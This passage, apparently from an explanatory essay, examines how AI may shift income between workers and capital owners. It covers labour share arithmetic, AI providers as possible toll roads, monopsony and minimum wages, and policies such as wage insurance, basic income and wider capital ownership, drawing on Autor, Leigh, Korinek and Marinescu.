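Pay has lately done worse than these models suggest it could. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One year of data is weak evidence, especially when prices are rising quickly.

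The arithmetic supports Autor's alarm at the idea of a further 20-point fall in the labour share. If the share dropped from 52.4 to 32.4 per cent, output per worker would have to grow by about 60 per cent to keep average pay unchanged. At 2 per cent a year, that growth would take 24 years.

### Who would own the AI?

Leigh accepts that AI may narrow wage gaps, but he expects the largest gains to go to people who own capital. When AI takes over a task, the income from that task moves from a worker to the owner of the machine. Leigh cites a model by Benjamin Moll of the London School of Economics and his colleagues in which automation also raises the return on wealth. If the owner reinvests everything, $1 million grows over 30 years to $4.3 million at 5 per cent a year and to $7.6 million at 7 per cent, while a family with no savings gains nothing from the higher rate.

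Leigh also worries that only a few companies might own the technology. Factories owned their electrical machinery and offices owned their computers, but many firms now rent AI from a small number of providers. If banks, law firms and shops all depend on the same few systems, Leigh argues, the providers could become toll roads for the whole economy. The town's AI company is in this position when it takes the full $950.

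Leigh's comparison of AI providers to toll roads holds only if customers have no good alternative. If a rival's model is nearly as good, a provider that raises its prices will lose customers, and most of the gains will go to the firms that use AI or to the people who buy from them. Providers' power to raise prices therefore depends less on the number of leading companies than on how far they are ahead of the next best. Fierce competition would weaken the toll-road argument, but it would not answer Leigh's argument about capital, because the owners of data centres, chip factories and land could still earn more.

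It is too early to tell who will get most of the gains from AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) concludes with moderate confidence that AI already helps people with many tasks, but that the profits from it remain concentrated and workers' incomes have not yet clearly benefited. It also notes that researchers lack the detailed data to link people's use of AI to changes in their income.

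### If labour loses most of its value

Korinek, who chaired the 2021 webinar, asked Autor to consider a more extreme case. Suppose machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, so that an hour of human work is worth two cents, while food and other necessities cost a dollar a day. There would still be jobs, and wages would be almost perfectly equal, but nobody could live on them because a day's necessities would take 50 hours of work to buy.

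Wages would fall in step with the cost of machines, as they did for routine work. This would happen to everyone only if machines took over care and manual work as well as cognitive work. Work that customers insisted a person do would keep some value, though a great many people would compete for it.

Autor replied that he saw no early signs of this and considered it relatively distant. If it did happen, he said, the result would be a "fabulously wealthy society with no obvious means of distributing income", because most people's claim on income rests on the scarcity of their labour. Korinek thought this differed only in degree from what less skilled workers had already experienced. Five years later, on Stewart's podcast, Acemoglu also expected slower change than the AI companies predict, but he said he could not in good conscience rule out that it would all happen within five years.

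### Is bargaining power the real problem?

In the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argue that deliberate policy decisions, not technology, have held pay down by weakening unions and letting the federal minimum wage lose value. On this view, a care assistant earns little because she cannot afford to turn down a bad offer, and the best AI policy is to strengthen her bargaining position.

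Autor gave some of the best evidence for this at the webinar. American workers with little education earned $10.33 an hour in 2015, and similar Canadians earned about a third more after adjusting for prices. McDonald's workers do basically the same job in both countries, so neither skill nor technology can account for the difference. He thinks institutions explain differences between countries at least as much as technology and globalisation do.

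Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who also spoke at the webinar, explained how employers can pay workers less than the value of what they produce. Employers have this power, called *monopsony* power, when workers have few other job options. Suppose a care home has ten assistants on $15 an hour, each of whom produces $20 worth of care an hour. To attract an eleventh, it would have to offer $16 and raise the other ten to $16 too. She would cost it $26 an hour, $16 in wages and $10 in raises for the others, so it doesn't hire her. If the law sets a minimum wage of $16, the home has to give the first ten that raise anyway. Hiring the eleventh then adds only $16 an hour, less than the $20 she produces, so the home hires her. Marinescu's research found this pattern across American states, where higher minimum wages tended to increase employment in places with less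 competition for workers.

However, comparisons between rich countries are bound to make technology look unimportant, because they all have much the same technology. These comparisons can explain why a Canadian earns more than an American, but not why pay gaps have widened in both countries. Autor told the webinar that median pay has failed to keep up with average pay in most advanced economies, which suggests a shared cause. Technology is an obvious candidate, though unions have also weakened in most of those countries.

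Technology also affects bargaining power. If AI made air traffic controllers easy to replace, they would lose much of their power to demand high pay, even if their union kept all its legal rights. Katya Klinova, then at the Partnership on AI, gave the webinar an example of the limits of union contracts. An American hotel workers' union had won a contract requiring Marriott to give 165 days' notice of automation and offer retraining, but the union had no contract with Airbnb, which took business from the hotels.

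Technology and bargaining power are better treated as parts of one explanation of wages. An employer will pay a worker no more than she adds to output, and she will accept no less than her next-best offer. Bargaining power determines where her wage falls between those limits, and AI can move both limits. If a care assistant produces $20 an hour and earns $15, a union or a minimum wage could raise her pay by up to $5 an hour. In Korinek's scenario, she produces only two cents' worth, and neither could raise her pay above that.

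### Which policies address which problem?

A minimum wage raises the lowest pay, so it can narrow the wage gap and stop crowding from driving carers' pay down. But if many more people wanted care jobs than employers would hire at that wage, some would be out of work. A minimum wage also does little about the income that goes to owners.

*Wage insurance* pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, usually for a limited time. If it covered half the difference, an analyst who went from $45 an hour to a $15 care job would receive another $15 an hour. Autor told Mounk that it works better than the retraining the United States offered to people who lost jobs to Chinese imports. But the existing carers would get nothing, and their pay could fall further if the insurance encouraged more analysts to join them.

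Autor favours policies that make jobs pay well over ones that compensate people afterwards. He told Mounk that workers would much rather have unions and minimum wages than a consolation prize, and that a cheque cannot restore someone's self-esteem. For the same reason, he is not a fan of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In the webinar he said it was an answer to a lack of work, which was not yet a problem. Marinescu was more favourable, because people would still receive a basic income if their labour lost its value.

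Wider ownership of capital would directly reduce inequality in all income. If the ten villagers owned the capital in equal shares, AI would reduce the Gini coefficient for all income from 0.22 to 0.13, instead of raising it from 0.41 to 0.48. Marinescu suggested that wealth taxes could gradually reduce the concentration of ownership. Another proposal, raised on Stewart's podcast, is to give people property rights in their data, which could entitle workers to a share of the profits from systems trained on their work.

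Klinova worried that sharing the income from machines would be politically fragile, because each generation of owners would have to agree to it even though they no longer needed anyone else's labour. Autor compared the danger to that in countries that live on oil or diamonds, which tend to be badly governed because a small group can easily seize the only source of income. He argued for improving pay and job quality now, while employers still need workers, rather than waiting until one person owns everything and then trying to take it back.
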